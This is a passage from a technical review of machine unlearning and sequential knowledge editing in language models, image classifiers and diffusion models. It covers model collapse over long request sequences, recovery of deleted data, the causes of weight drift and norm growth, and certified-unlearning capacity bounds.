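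With a KL term, NPO's decline largely levelled off. The Llama model lost only 0.08 between the 60th and 300th requests. On a third model, Llama-2-7B-chat, the same rule scored 0.86 after 60 requests and 0.82 after 300, with no steady decline in between.

Ascent with a retained-set loss raised its score on Llama-3-8B from 0.01 to 0.48, probably because every request trained the model on retained items again, so it gradually relearned what the first deletions had destroyed. This recovery isn't dependable, though. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.43 over the first 180 requests, fell to 0.06 and ended at 0.21.

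### Shorter series with larger requests

A single large deletion request can also ruin a model. Zare Zade and colleagues tested this on the news articles in MUSE, a benchmark for deleting news articles and books. Gradient ascent with a retained-set loss cut the score on retained knowledge from 55.5 to 0.7, while NPO cut it only to 50.5.

They also ran sequences of nine or ten requests on TOFU, with each request deleting 1%, 5% or 10% of the fictitious authors. All the methods included the ordinary retained-set loss. Gradient ascent collapsed immediately at every request size. NPO's scores started moderately good and then fell when each request deleted 5% or 10%.

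Their own method trains the model to imitate a copy of itself with blurred attention, which recalls facts poorly but still writes grammatical text. When each request deleted 10% of the authors, the average of the method's forgetting and utility scores stayed close to 75 out of 100, even after 90% of the authors had been deleted. The fixed target and the lower bound on the loss probably help, but they can't be the whole explanation, because training a model to reply that it doesn't know also has a fixed target, and that method got worse over the sequence. Even a single request to delete 5% of the authors reduced its utility score to zero, presumably because the model learned to refuse questions about everyone.

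Before these longer tests, Shi, Lee and colleagues reported in their 2024 paper introducing MUSE that existing methods lost utility over successive requests. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, ran four consecutive requests on the MUSE news articles with SimNPO, a newer version of NPO that drops the reference model. Retained knowledge fell by 37.1%, but by only 3.0% when they added a loss term that pushes the model's internal states for forget-set text away from those for retained text.

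A percentage fall doesn't show the starting score. In Tang and Khanna's single-request test on the same benchmark, the model scored 42.4 on retained knowledge with the extra term and 47.8 without it. If the two sequences started from those scores, they would have ended at about 41 and 30, so the model with the extra term would still have retained much more. But the term also made each successive deletion less effective, and some of the stability may have come from deleting less of the requested material.

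### Matching the rule to the request

FIT starts from the idea that no single rule suits every deletion. It handles each request in three stages.

The first stage filters out repetition. FIT splits the request into chunks and compares each one with the text of earlier deletions. Similar wording can state different facts, as in "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob", so FIT discards a similar chunk only if removing it has little effect on the model's loss on the request. GPT-4o rated the discarded text between 1.5 and 2 on a five-point scale of sensitivity.

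In its second stage, FIT chooses an update rule for each request based on an importance score, which is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the request's input embeddings. Requests with a low score can get an aggressive rule such as random labels, those with a medium score can get a rule such as NPO, and those with a high score can get a cautious rule such as NPO with a KL term.

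In the third stage, FIT chooses which layers to update. It sets each layer's weights to zero in turn, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and updates only the quarter of layers with the largest effect (8 of 32 in Llama-3-8B).

Xu and colleagues removed one stage at a time to see how much each contributed on Llama-3-8B:

| Version of FIT | $U$ after 60 requests | 180 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
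| All three stages | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Without filtering | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without layer selection | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Without choosing a rule | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Only the version without a choice of rule collapsed, and it had shown no sign of collapse after 60 requests. The other two lost accuracy early and then changed little. But using one rule throughout does not always cause collapse, since NPO with a KL term ended at 0.60 without any of FIT's stages. Avoiding collapse may depend on keeping aggressive rules away from sensitive requests, rather than on switching between rules.

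### Image classifiers: steady, eroding or no longer forgetting

Repeated deletion does not always lower a model's accuracy on the classes it keeps. Park and colleagues deleted nine of the 100 classes in a standard set of small photographs, three at a time. They repeated the experiment with different classes and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy on new images, in percent. The last two columns show accuracy on the first three classes deleted, which the model should no longer recognise.

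| Method | Retained classes, after request 1 | After request 3 | First deleted classes, after request 1 | After request 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 76.6 | 77.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCRUB | 77.2 | 78.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| SalUn | 72.0 | 71.6 | 1.3 | 16.1 |
| SSD | 68.5 | 37.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Boundary shrinking | 63.2 | 51.7 | 12.9 | 45.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.3 | 64.7 | 16.3 | 68.8 |
| Training on retained data only | 76.7 | 72.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
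| SAFER | 75.7 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SSD identifies weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retained set, and shrinks them. SCRUB trains the model to stay close to its earlier predictions on retained images and move away from them on deleted ones. After three requests, SCRUB's retained accuracy was still 78%, while SSD's had dropped to 38%. The standard deviation for SSD was 30 points, so the result depended heavily on which classes Park and colleagues deleted. The pattern was clearer on a set of face photographs, where SSD fell from 85% to 23% and then to 2%, while SCRUB stayed at 95%.

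These results may somewhat overstate the loss of accuracy. Park and colleagues tuned each method for the first request and kept the same settings for later ones, even though the model had changed by then. This makes the comparison fair, but someone running a real system could retune between requests.

Stable retained accuracy can also mean that a method has stopped deleting anything. In a third test, the model estimated people's age groups from photographs, and each request deleted 20 people. A model retrained without them had learned enough from other faces to get the age group right for about 72% of the people in each request. SCRUB got 77% right on the first request, but 99.6% on the second and 100% on the third. Its accuracy on retained photographs was close to 100% throughout, so anyone checking only that would have missed the failure.

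### Deleted data that come back

The last two columns of the table show what Park and colleagues call forgetting reversal. After gradient ascent removed the first three classes, the model recognised 16% of their images. After gradient ascent removed three different classes, the model recognised 69% of the images from the first three, so the second deletion had nearly undone the first.

Part of the reason may be that a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and lowering one class's score raises the probability of all the others, including those deleted earlier. Suppose a request to delete cats has lowered the cat score, so that a photograph of a cat now scores 3 for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for every other class. The model labels it a dog. If a later request to delete dogs lowers the dog score to 1, the model labels the photograph a cat again.

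A deleted class can return only if the network still holds what it needs to recognise it. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, found that after several common deletion methods, the deeper layers of an image classifier still separated the deleted class from the others. Part of the change was in the bias, a constant that the last layer adds to each class's score. A strongly negative bias stops the model from choosing a class but leaves the features behind it in place, and a later update can easily shift the scores again.

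Park and colleagues' method, SAFER, tries to prevent both the loss of retained accuracy and the return of deleted classes. For retained images, it keeps each class's internal features close together and separate from those of other classes. For deleted images, it trains the model towards a random mixture of the retained classes. Classes from earlier requests get a target probability of zero in that mixture, so each new deletion also pushes their predicted probabilities down.

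The second part of the method seems essential. After the third request on the 100-class photographs, a version with only the feature terms scored 0.39 and the full method scored 0.998, on a scale where 1 means the same accuracies as the retrained model. SAFER did less well on the age-group task, where the target accuracy on deleted people is above zero. After the third request, it classified 79% of the previously deleted people correctly, compared with 67% for the retrained model.

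Language models can recover deleted text too, even without another deletion request. Tang and Khanna took a model that had forgotten part of TOFU through SimNPO and trained it on a tenth of the forget set (40 examples). Within 32 steps, the model closed 53% of the gap to its state before the deletion. The term that separates internal states slowed the recovery but didn't stop it.

Compressing a model can also bring deleted data back. Xu and colleagues give the example of a weight that was 2.301 before a deletion and 2.413 after it. Storing each weight with only 4 bits could round both values to 2.286, which would undo the deletion's effect on that weight. Small weight changes help retained accuracy but are easier to undo. In their tests, FIT resisted this compression better than the other methods.

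### Which causes have evidence behind them

Xu and colleagues attribute the decline in retained accuracy to overlap between requests, unstable update steps and parameter drift. The kind of evidence differs for each cause.

The argument about overlap is that similar requests have similar gradients, which add up and push the probability of shared words towards zero. The filtering test offers some support, since the final score fell from 0.71 to 0.63 without the filter. But filtering also means unlearning less text, which could reduce damage even if overlap were harmless. A cleaner test would compare two series of equal length, one with repetitive requests and one with unrelated ones.

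Stronger evidence links the damage to overlap between the deleted and retained data. Tang and Khanna first trained a model for 5 epochs (passes through the data) to separate the two kinds of text internally, without a forgetting loss. They then ran SimNPO for 10 epochs. The combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for 15 epochs of SimNPO alone. With NPO, the corresponding scores were 0.704 and 0.654. The deletion method was the same in each comparison, so the better starting point probably explains the gain. But they tested only a single request, so the results don't show how much overlap adds to the damage over a long series of requests.

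The best evidence that unstable steps are a cause is the comparison of update rules on the same 300 requests. Adding a KL term to NPO raised the final score on Llama-3-8B from 0.09 to 0.60. Adding one to gradient ascent made no difference, as expected if the unbounded loss eventually overwhelms any penalty. The comparison shows that the choice of loss function matters, but not that instability is the reason, because a different loss function also changes how far the weights move and in which direction.

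The most direct measurements of drift come from image generators. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Stable Diffusion that could draw 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. They deleted 12 styles one after another and, in a separate run, 12 objects. A classifier checked whether each new image showed the style or object in the prompt. The first deletion did little harm. Over the following requests, the generator rapidly lost styles and objects outside the deletion requests, and after 12 deletions it could no longer produce a meaningful picture. Deleting celebrities caused a similar collapse after only six people, and the problem also appeared in a second generator, SDXL.

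Lee and colleagues compared sequential removal with simultaneous removal, which restarts from the original weights at each request and deletes everything requested so far in one run. Simultaneous removal preserved the other styles and objects much better. It also kept the weights at a nearly constant distance from the originals regardless of the number of deletions, while sequential removal moved them further away with each request. Deleting 12 concepts therefore doesn't in itself require a large change to the model. Simultaneous removal takes more computation because every new request repeats all the earlier deletions, but batching requests would reduce this.

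Sequential removal drifted much further than the other procedure even when both took the same number of training steps. Lee and colleagues stopped each procedure as soon as it reached 99% success at forgetting, and after six concepts each had taken 2,100 steps in total.

This rules out the number of steps as the explanation for the drift, but it doesn't prove that drift caused the collapse. Lee and colleagues also found that several ways of limiting weight changes improved retention, which makes it more likely that drift contributed. The direction of the drift matters as well as its distance. When they deleted the style "Abstractionism", the model retained other styles less well the closer their names were to it in the model's text representation.

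The direction of the weight changes may also explain why sequential removal drifts so far. One method Lee and colleagues tested deletes a concept by training the generator to draw something else, called an anchor, in its place. They found that the weight changes depended mainly on the anchor, and that deleting different concepts with the same anchor moved the weights in very similar directions. If successive requests share an anchor, their changes would add up almost in a straight line. If the concepts were removed simultaneously, a single change in that direction could be enough for all of them.

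## What thousands of factual edits do to a language model

Most knowledge editors change only one or a few weight matrices and calculate the change with a formula instead of training the whole model. Even so, a long series of these edits can ruin a model.

### One edit in two steps

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. The first turns the model's internal state into a vector called a key. The second turns the key into an output vector, which the layer adds to the internal state. Experiments with ROME, an early editing method, suggested that recalling a fact depends heavily on a few of these blocks, so editing methods usually change the second matrix in those blocks.

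*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) describes editing as two steps. In its example, the edit should make a model complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". The key is the vector that reaches the second matrix at the end of the word "Malaysia". The first step leaves the weights unchanged and uses gradient descent to find an output vector that would make the model answer "Singapore". The search puts various random phrases before the sentence so that the vector works in different contexts.

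The second step looks for a matrix $\hat W$ that turns the key into that output vector but treats other keys as before. If $W_0$ is the matrix before the edit, $\hat W$ minimises

$$\lambda\sum_i\lVert\hat Wk_0^i-W_0k_0^i\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert\hat Wk_e^j-v_e^j\rVert^2$$

The first sum is the preservation term. It covers a sample of keys $k_0^i$ for knowledge that should not change, such as the capital of France. The second is the memorization term, which covers the edited keys $k_e^j$ and their target outputs $v_e^j$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Because this is a least-squares problem, its solution is a formula:

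$$\hat W=W_0+(V-W_0K)\,K^\top\left(\lambda K_0K_0^\top+KK^\top\right)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the edited keys and targets, and those of $K_0$ are the preserved keys.

In the earlier two-input example, the old weights are $(1,0)$, the old input is $(1,0)$, and the new input $(0.6,0.8)$ has a target of 0. With the old input as the preserved key, the formula gives $(1,-0.75)$, the joint solution that training on the new example alone did not find. A real matrix handles far more facts than it has input dimensions, so the preserved keys point in almost every direction and most edits disturb some of them a little.

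The main editors treat the two terms differently. ROME changes one fact at a time, in one layer, and requires the new output to be exact. EMMET extends ROME to batches of facts. MEMIT minimises the objective above for many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, from 2024, allows changes only in directions that the preserved keys do not use, and adds a penalty for disturbing earlier edits. In the two-input example, only the second weight could change under this restriction, which also gives $(1,-0.75)$.

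In theory, AlphaEdit leaves the outputs for preserved keys unchanged. But *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the protection is only approximate, because AlphaEdit computes the unused directions from a finite sample of keys. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original results after 2,000 edits. Those results already include some damage, with Llama 3 8B's score on facts about similar subjects falling from 89% to 69%.

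That score comes from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements that most of these studies use. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A neighbouring fact counts as retained if the model still gives its true answer a higher probability than the answer introduced by the edit. A model so damaged that it ranks the two answers at random therefore scores about 50% on both tests.

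### How many edits each method survives

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues used ROME to apply up to 1,000 edits, one at a time, to models such as GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. Performance declined slowly at first, then abruptly after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits. Until the abrupt decline, nearly every new edit still worked.

The edit that disabled the model seems to have been unusually damaging, which the accuracy curves alone did not show. On average, disabling edits left the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did.

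Later studies ran longer sequences, but many put 100 facts into each weight update, so an experiment with 10,000 edits may involve only 100 updates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mostly used batches of 100 in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 separate updates with one fact each in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*.

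| Editor | Facts per update | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1 | Abrupt decline after 100 to 1,000 edits | Gupta and colleagues, 2024 |
| MEMIT | 1 | Failed by 2,000 edits | Liu and colleagues |
| MEMIT | 100 | Rapid decline after 1,000 edits, collapse by 2,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 1 | Failed by 2,000 edits | Liu and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 1 | 94% of edits still worked after 3,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
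| AlphaEdit | 100 | Stable to 3,000 edits, worse after about 5,000 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | General ability collapsed after 8,000 edits | Zhang and colleagues |

AlphaEdit usually lasts longer than MEMIT, but the two results with one fact per update are hard to reconcile. Liu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and the settings may have differed too.

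The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of editor. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that after 1,000 edits with MEMIT, a Qwen model scored 60.5% on a four-option general-knowledge exam, while a Mistral model fell to 24%, no better than guessing. AlphaEdit, which is supposed to be safer, reduced the Qwen model to 27.5%. Edit success stayed at 100% in all these runs and the score on neighbouring facts looked normal, so someone who checked only those two measures would have missed the collapse.

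### Overconfident edits and growing matrices

Gupta and colleagues (2025) identified two problems with these editors that might explain the damage. One is that they raise the probability of the new facts too far. Unedited Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer an average probability of 49% on facts it knew. For edited facts, the average was 77% with MEMIT, 75% with AlphaEdit and 99% with EMMET. Gradient descent in the first step keeps raising the probability of "Singapore" long after it has become the most likely answer, and a more extreme target generally needs a larger weight change.

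The proposed remedy is early stopping, which ends the first step about when the new answer becomes the most likely one in every context. This lowered the average probability to 41% with MEMIT and 33% with AlphaEdit. It also delayed the loss of general ability with both methods and cut MEMIT's time per edit from 8.7 to 3.3 seconds.

The edited matrices also keep growing. The norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so it measures the overall size of the weights. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the norm of the edited matrices had grown more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit. The matrices in neighbouring layers did not change.

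This growth can make the other layers' contributions too small to matter. Every layer adds its output to the same running total, and the model rescales that total to a standard size before choosing a word. Suppose the edited layers contribute a vector of length 1, and all the others together contribute one of length 5 at right angles to it. Rescaling the total to length 1 leaves the other layers with a component of 0.98. If the edited layers' contribution grows to 10, that component falls to 0.45, and at 100 it falls to 0.05, even though the other layers have not changed.

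Something similar happened in Llama 3 8B. Before editing, layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the total length of all the layers' outputs. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and MEMIT's five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this importance hacking, because the edits succeed partly by making the edited layers' outputs larger relative to those of the other layers.

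The ENCORE editor combines early stopping with a norm penalty. The penalty adds $\lambda_n\lVert\hat W-W_0\rVert^2$ to MEMIT's objective to discourage large weight changes. The table shows scores for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

| Editor | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| MEMIT + early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
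| MEMIT + norm penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| ENCORE | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |

With MEMIT alone, all three scores are close to chance (50%). ENCORE kept most of the edits. Gupta and colleagues report that it caused no noticeable loss on six general tasks, but each task had only 100 questions, so a small loss would be hard to detect. ENCORE's score on neighbouring facts is low compared with the roughly 90% that other studies report for the unedited model. ENCORE seems to prevent collapse, but it does not stop edits from affecting similar facts.

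### Leading directions that rotate

Zhang and colleagues looked for the damage inside the edited matrix. Any weight matrix is a sum of independent channels. Each channel picks out one direction in the input, multiplies the signal by a number called a singular value, and sends the result along one direction in the output. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. These are the matrix's singular directions, and the leading ones have the largest singular values. For example, the matrix

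$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has a strong channel that multiplies the first input by 10 and a weak one that passes on the second input unchanged.

General ability seems to depend heavily on the strongest channels. Zhang and colleagues added random noise of the same total size to different groups of channels in Llama 3 8B. Noise in the strongest channels sharply reduced scores on general language tasks, while noise in the weakest did almost nothing. When they kept only enough of the strongest channels to account for 5% of the sum of all singular values, the model retained 63% of its original performance. This second result is less convincing because most of the tasks are yes-or-no questions, so guessing may account for much of that score.

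In a test of 2,000 edits made with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100, edit success and general ability stayed stable until about round 10, then fell quickly and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Over the same rounds, the leading singular directions slowly rotated until they were almost at right angles to their original positions. AlphaEdit caused the same rotation more slowly, over 10,000 edits.

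The proposed remedy, REVIVE, filters the updates from any editor that changes weights. It protects the leading channels that together make up a chosen share, usually 10%, of the sum of the matrix's singular values. It rewrites each proposed update in terms of the matrix's singular directions, then deletes every part that reads from a protected input direction or writes to a protected output direction. If the first channel of the small matrix above were protected, an update could change only the bottom right entry. The filter adds about 2% to MEMIT's running time on Llama 3 8B.

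After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT's edit success was 62% on its own and 96% with REVIVE, a filter added to the editor. Models edited with the filter kept an average of 86% of their original performance on general tasks, whereas performance with MEMIT alone had fallen to nearly zero by 3,000 edits. After 20,000 edits in 200 updates, edit success with REVIVE was still 92% for MEMIT and 97.5% for AlphaEdit.

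Under MEMIT with REVIVE, the score on neighbouring facts still fell from 90% before editing to 62% after 10,000 edits and 57% after 20,000. Raising the share of protected channels from 10% to 30% increased the score after 10,000 edits from 62% to 72%, but reduced edit success from 96% to 89%.

### Causes or companions of collapse?

Rotation and norm growth may partly reflect the same change. Suppose edits add 20 to the bottom right entry of the small matrix, making it 21. The leading direction turns by 90° because this channel is now the strongest, but the original strong channel still multiplies its input by 10. In GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix grew from 106 to 5,590 in 2,000 MEMIT edits, so the leading directions of the edited matrix must have come mostly from the edits. The rotation therefore does not prove that editing destroyed the original channels.

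Performance began to fall after about round 10, but the leading channels' overall similarity to the originals dropped sharply only after about round 15. The sharp drop therefore cannot have started the decline in performance, although the slower rotation before it might have.

The interventions do not distinguish between the two explanations either. ENCORE's penalty discourages any weight change, even one that rotates the leading directions without increasing the matrix's norm. REVIVE targets the directions, but it also kept the GPT-J matrix's norm at 163 after 10,000 edits, compared with 20,947 without the filter. A cleaner test would shrink each edited matrix back to its original norm without changing its directions.

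Some evidence suggests that norm growth is not a complete explanation. Adding the penalty to EMMET did not noticeably improve general ability, and it reduced edit success. Forgetting does not require norm growth, since ordinary fine-tuning causes forgetting but barely changes the norm. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* measured the sum of the absolute values of the weights in an edited layer of GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The sum rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, but fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%.

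Norm growth may also result from collapse. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as edit success and general ability fell. They note that the keys and the requested corrections can grow along with the weights. A damaged model would then produce larger corrections, which would damage it further. This feedback loop could turn a gradual decline into a sudden one, whatever caused the first damage.

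In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) propose another cause, which is that edits make large relative changes in directions where the model's internal states normally vary very little. Adding 0.01 is a 100% change in a direction that usually varies by 0.01, but only a 0.1% change in one that varies by 10. Larger relative changes were associated with worse edit success for MEMIT and ROME, but there was no significant association for AlphaEdit. A large relative change may also have little effect if the model makes little use of that direction, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

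### Making 10,000 updates equivalent to one

Applying all the edits in one batch does much less damage than applying them one at a time. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, batch editing still worked with 10,000 facts. Their November 2026 paper shows how to get the same result when the facts arrive in sequence. If $\Delta_j$ is the total weight change after $j$ edits, the next edit gives

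$$\Delta_{j+1}=\Delta_j+\left(r_{j+1}-\Delta_jk_{j+1}\right)k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

Here $r_{j+1}$ is the change in output that the new edit requires, measured on a saved copy of the original model. The term $\Delta_jk_{j+1}$ is the change that earlier edits already cause for the same key, so the update supplies only the difference. The matrix $A_{j+1}$ combines the preserved keys with all the keys edited so far. Since the editor can update this matrix after each request, it does not have to store every earlier edit.

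The table shows the total weight change under three rules in a worst case with a single weight. Every edit has a key of 1 and requests a change of 1, and the preserved keys contribute 1 to $A$.

| How the editor treats earlier edits | After 1 edit | 100 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them, like MEMIT | 0.5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Only penalises disturbing them, like AlphaEdit | 0.5 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
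| Also subtracts their effect | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case norm follows the same pattern in general. It grows in proportion to the number of edits under the first rule, grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number under the second, and stays below a constant under the third. The proof assumes that the keys and requested changes stay bounded, which may stop being true as a model nears collapse. Taking both from the original model avoids this problem.

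With the third rule, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91% of facts after 10,000 separate updates, down from 99% after 1,000. Over the same interval, its score on the general-knowledge exam fell from 72.5% to 70.5%, and the norms of the edited matrices rose by at most 25%. One would expect this slow loss of edits if no single matrix can fit all the requests and the formula yields a compromise among them.

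This resembles the result for image generators, where deleting all the concepts together from the original weights kept drift nearly constant. Liu and colleagues also tried four filters that adjust each update after the editor has calculated it, but they did not test REVIVE. The filters delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits when applied to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits. The exact match with batch editing holds for a single layer, or for several layers if the editor handles each one independently. MEMIT normally edits several layers that affect one another, which makes the match only approximate.

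### Tests closer to ordinary use

Most of the scores above come from comparing the probabilities of short answers. Ren and colleagues instead let the edited models write freely and used another language model to judge whether the answers were right. With ROME and most other editors that change weights, all scores fell to nearly zero over a sequence of edits.

AlphaEdit held up much better, but its scores were modest. After the full sequence, 69% of the edits worked on Llama 3.1 8B, and 56% worked when the questions were reworded. On a version of the model trained for step-by-step reasoning, 46% worked. That model's score on unrelated questions fell from 15.5% to 8%, so it was already low before editing. Its reasoning also often returned to the outdated fact, even when the edit had changed the next word as intended. A simple method that looks up new facts outside the weights did better than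 every editor that changed the weights.

Large numbers of edits can also affect safety. Suresh and Hariharan found that models with good refusal behaviour at the start got worse at refusing after many AlphaEdit edits.

Some weaknesses of editing appear without a long sequence of edits. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to give Qwen3-32B a single batch of new facts, such as the names of new company heads. The edited model answered 96.5% of direct questions about these facts correctly, but only 4.3% of questions that required combining a new fact with something it already knew. Fine-tuning an adapter on questions of the second kind raised the score to 94%. Because AlphaEdit added the facts in one batch, its low score cannot come from accumulated damage, so preventing collapse would not be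 enough to make the edited facts useful.

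## How many deletions can be guaranteed safe

The deletion rules tested on language models have no guarantees, and researchers learned which ones caused collapse only by running a long series of requests. Certified unlearning instead provides a proof that the updated model is statistically close to one retrained without the deleted data.

### The certificate and its price

The proof concerns probabilities because the method adds random noise to the weights. Let $M$ be the model after a deletion and $M'$ the model that the same procedure would produce if the deleted data had never been there. A certificate with constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ means that, for every set $W$ of possible weights,

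$$\Pr[M\in W]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M'\in W]+\delta,$$

and that the same holds with $M$ and $M'$ swapped. If $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta$ is tiny, no outcome is more than about 1.65 times as likely in one case as in the other. Someone who inspects the weights therefore learns little about whether the deleted data were ever used. The definition is adapted from differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of every example from the start.

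The noise has to hide any remaining gap between the updated weights and the retrained ones. For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the standard formula requires noise in each weight about 5.3 times as large as the whole gap. In a model with 10,000 weights, the full noise vector is about 530 times as long as the gap, so even a small gap can require enough noise to lower accuracy.

In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) defined deletion capacity as the largest number of examples a method can delete while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible, even if an adversary picks the examples.

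No method can safely delete an unlimited number of examples. Suppose a model with a single weight estimates how often a coin lands heads, using squared error as its loss. It is trained on 1,000 tosses, 500 of them heads. Deleting 166 heads lowers the average of the remaining tosses to 0.4005 and produces an excess loss of 0.0099. One more deletion raises the excess loss above 0.01. Recomputing the average is exact retraining, so the excess loss comes entirely from the missing data. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can safely delete more than a fixed fraction of the data, even with access to all the remaining data.

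### Capacity and the number of weights

The simplest certified method adds enough noise to the weights to hide the removal of any $m$ examples, regardless of which ones people want deleted. Removing $m$ of $n$ examples can shift the best weights by a distance proportional to $m/n$. Each of the $d$ weights needs noise of that size, so the total length of the noise is proportional to $\sqrt d\,m/n$. Keeping this length below a fixed limit allows about $n/\sqrt d$ deletions.

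Sekhari and colleagues do better by using the deleted examples. Their method stores the curvature of the loss (its Hessian) when training ends. When a request arrives, it subtracts the contribution of the deleted examples and takes one step towards the place where retraining would end:

$$\bar w=\hat w+\frac{1}{n-m}\,\hat H^{-1}\sum_{z\in U}\nabla f(\hat w,z)$$

Here $\hat w$ holds the original weights, $U$ is the forget set, $f$ is the loss on one example, and $\hat H$ is the Hessian for the retained data. This is a Newton step, which treats the loss as quadratic, and its error is proportional to $(m/n)^2$. Deleting 1% of the data therefore leaves a gap of order 0.0001 for the noise to hide, instead of order 0.01. The total noise is now proportional to $\sqrt d\,(m/n)^2$, which allows about $n/d^{1/4}$ deletions.

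Both arguments require a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could end up. The Newton method also requires curvature of at least some $\lambda>0$ in every direction, which gives the loss a single lowest point. Deleting one example can then move that point only slightly, whereas in a deep network it might lead training to a different valley. The bound on the Newton step's error has $\lambda^3$ in its denominator, so halving the minimum curvature makes the bound eight times larger. If a convex loss has flat directions, Sekhari and colleagues add a small penalty on the size of the weights to add curvature.

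Later work settled how far these capacities can be improved. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, studied methods that store nothing about the training data except the model itself. If $\alpha$ is the permitted excess loss, their capacity is of order

$$\frac{n\,\varepsilon\,\alpha}{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}$$

and no such method can beat this by more than a constant factor. With curvature in every direction, $\sqrt\alpha$ replaces $\alpha$, which allows ten times as many deletions when $\alpha=0.01$.

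A method that can still use the retained data has a deletion capacity that does not depend on $d$. In *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) continue gradient descent on the retained set until the weights are very close to the optimum, then add a little noise. This gives a capacity of order $n\sqrt\alpha$, which is the best possible. Computation grows with $d$, but only in proportion to $nd$ times a logarithm.

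The table gives the orders of magnitude for a million training examples, ignoring constants and the effects of $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $\alpha$.

| What the method uses | Capacity | 10,000 weights | 100 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the trained model | $n/\sqrt d$ | 10,000 | 100 |
| The deleted examples and a stored Hessian | $n/d^{1/4}$ | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| The retained data | proportional to $n$ | a fixed share of the million | the same share |

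These capacities assume that the deleted examples resemble the rest. Allouah and colleagues show that a single outlier can make an update slower than retraining. If 999 numbers average zero and the thousandth is a million, the overall average is 1,000. Deleting the million returns the average to zero, so an update that starts from 1,000 has much further to go than retraining that starts near zero. To prevent this, they leave out the most extreme gradients during the original training, which made deletion up to ten times faster in a regression test.

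### Requests in sequence

All these capacities are for a single batch of deletions. Applying a certified method repeatedly weakens the certificate. For methods that store only the model, Huang and Canonne prove that $k$ requests in a row, each certified at $\varepsilon$, have a combined certificate of $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the certificate allows an outcome to become at most 1.1 times as likely after one request, 2.7 times after ten and 148 times after fifty. Approximation errors can also add up. In an earlier method based on Newton steps, they grew in proportion to the number of requests.

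*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) gives a method that keeps the error from growing indefinitely. After each request, the method starts from the previous weights, takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the current data, and adds noise to the copy it publishes. If each request moves the optimum by at most 1 unit and the gradient steps cut the distance to the optimum to a tenth, then a model that starts at the optimum has an error of at most 0.1 after the first request, 0.11 after the second and 0.111 after the third. The error never exceeds 0.112, because each update removes most of the error left by earlier ones.

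This guarantee requires a loss with curvature in every direction and a dataset that never shrinks below half its original size, because each deletion moves the optimum further when the dataset is small. Long sequences of deletions are possible only if new data replace some of the deleted data. Each gradient step also requires a full pass through the current data. With a million examples, 10,000 weights and $\varepsilon=1$, full retraining to the same accuracy would take only about nine more passes than a deletion update, ignoring constants.
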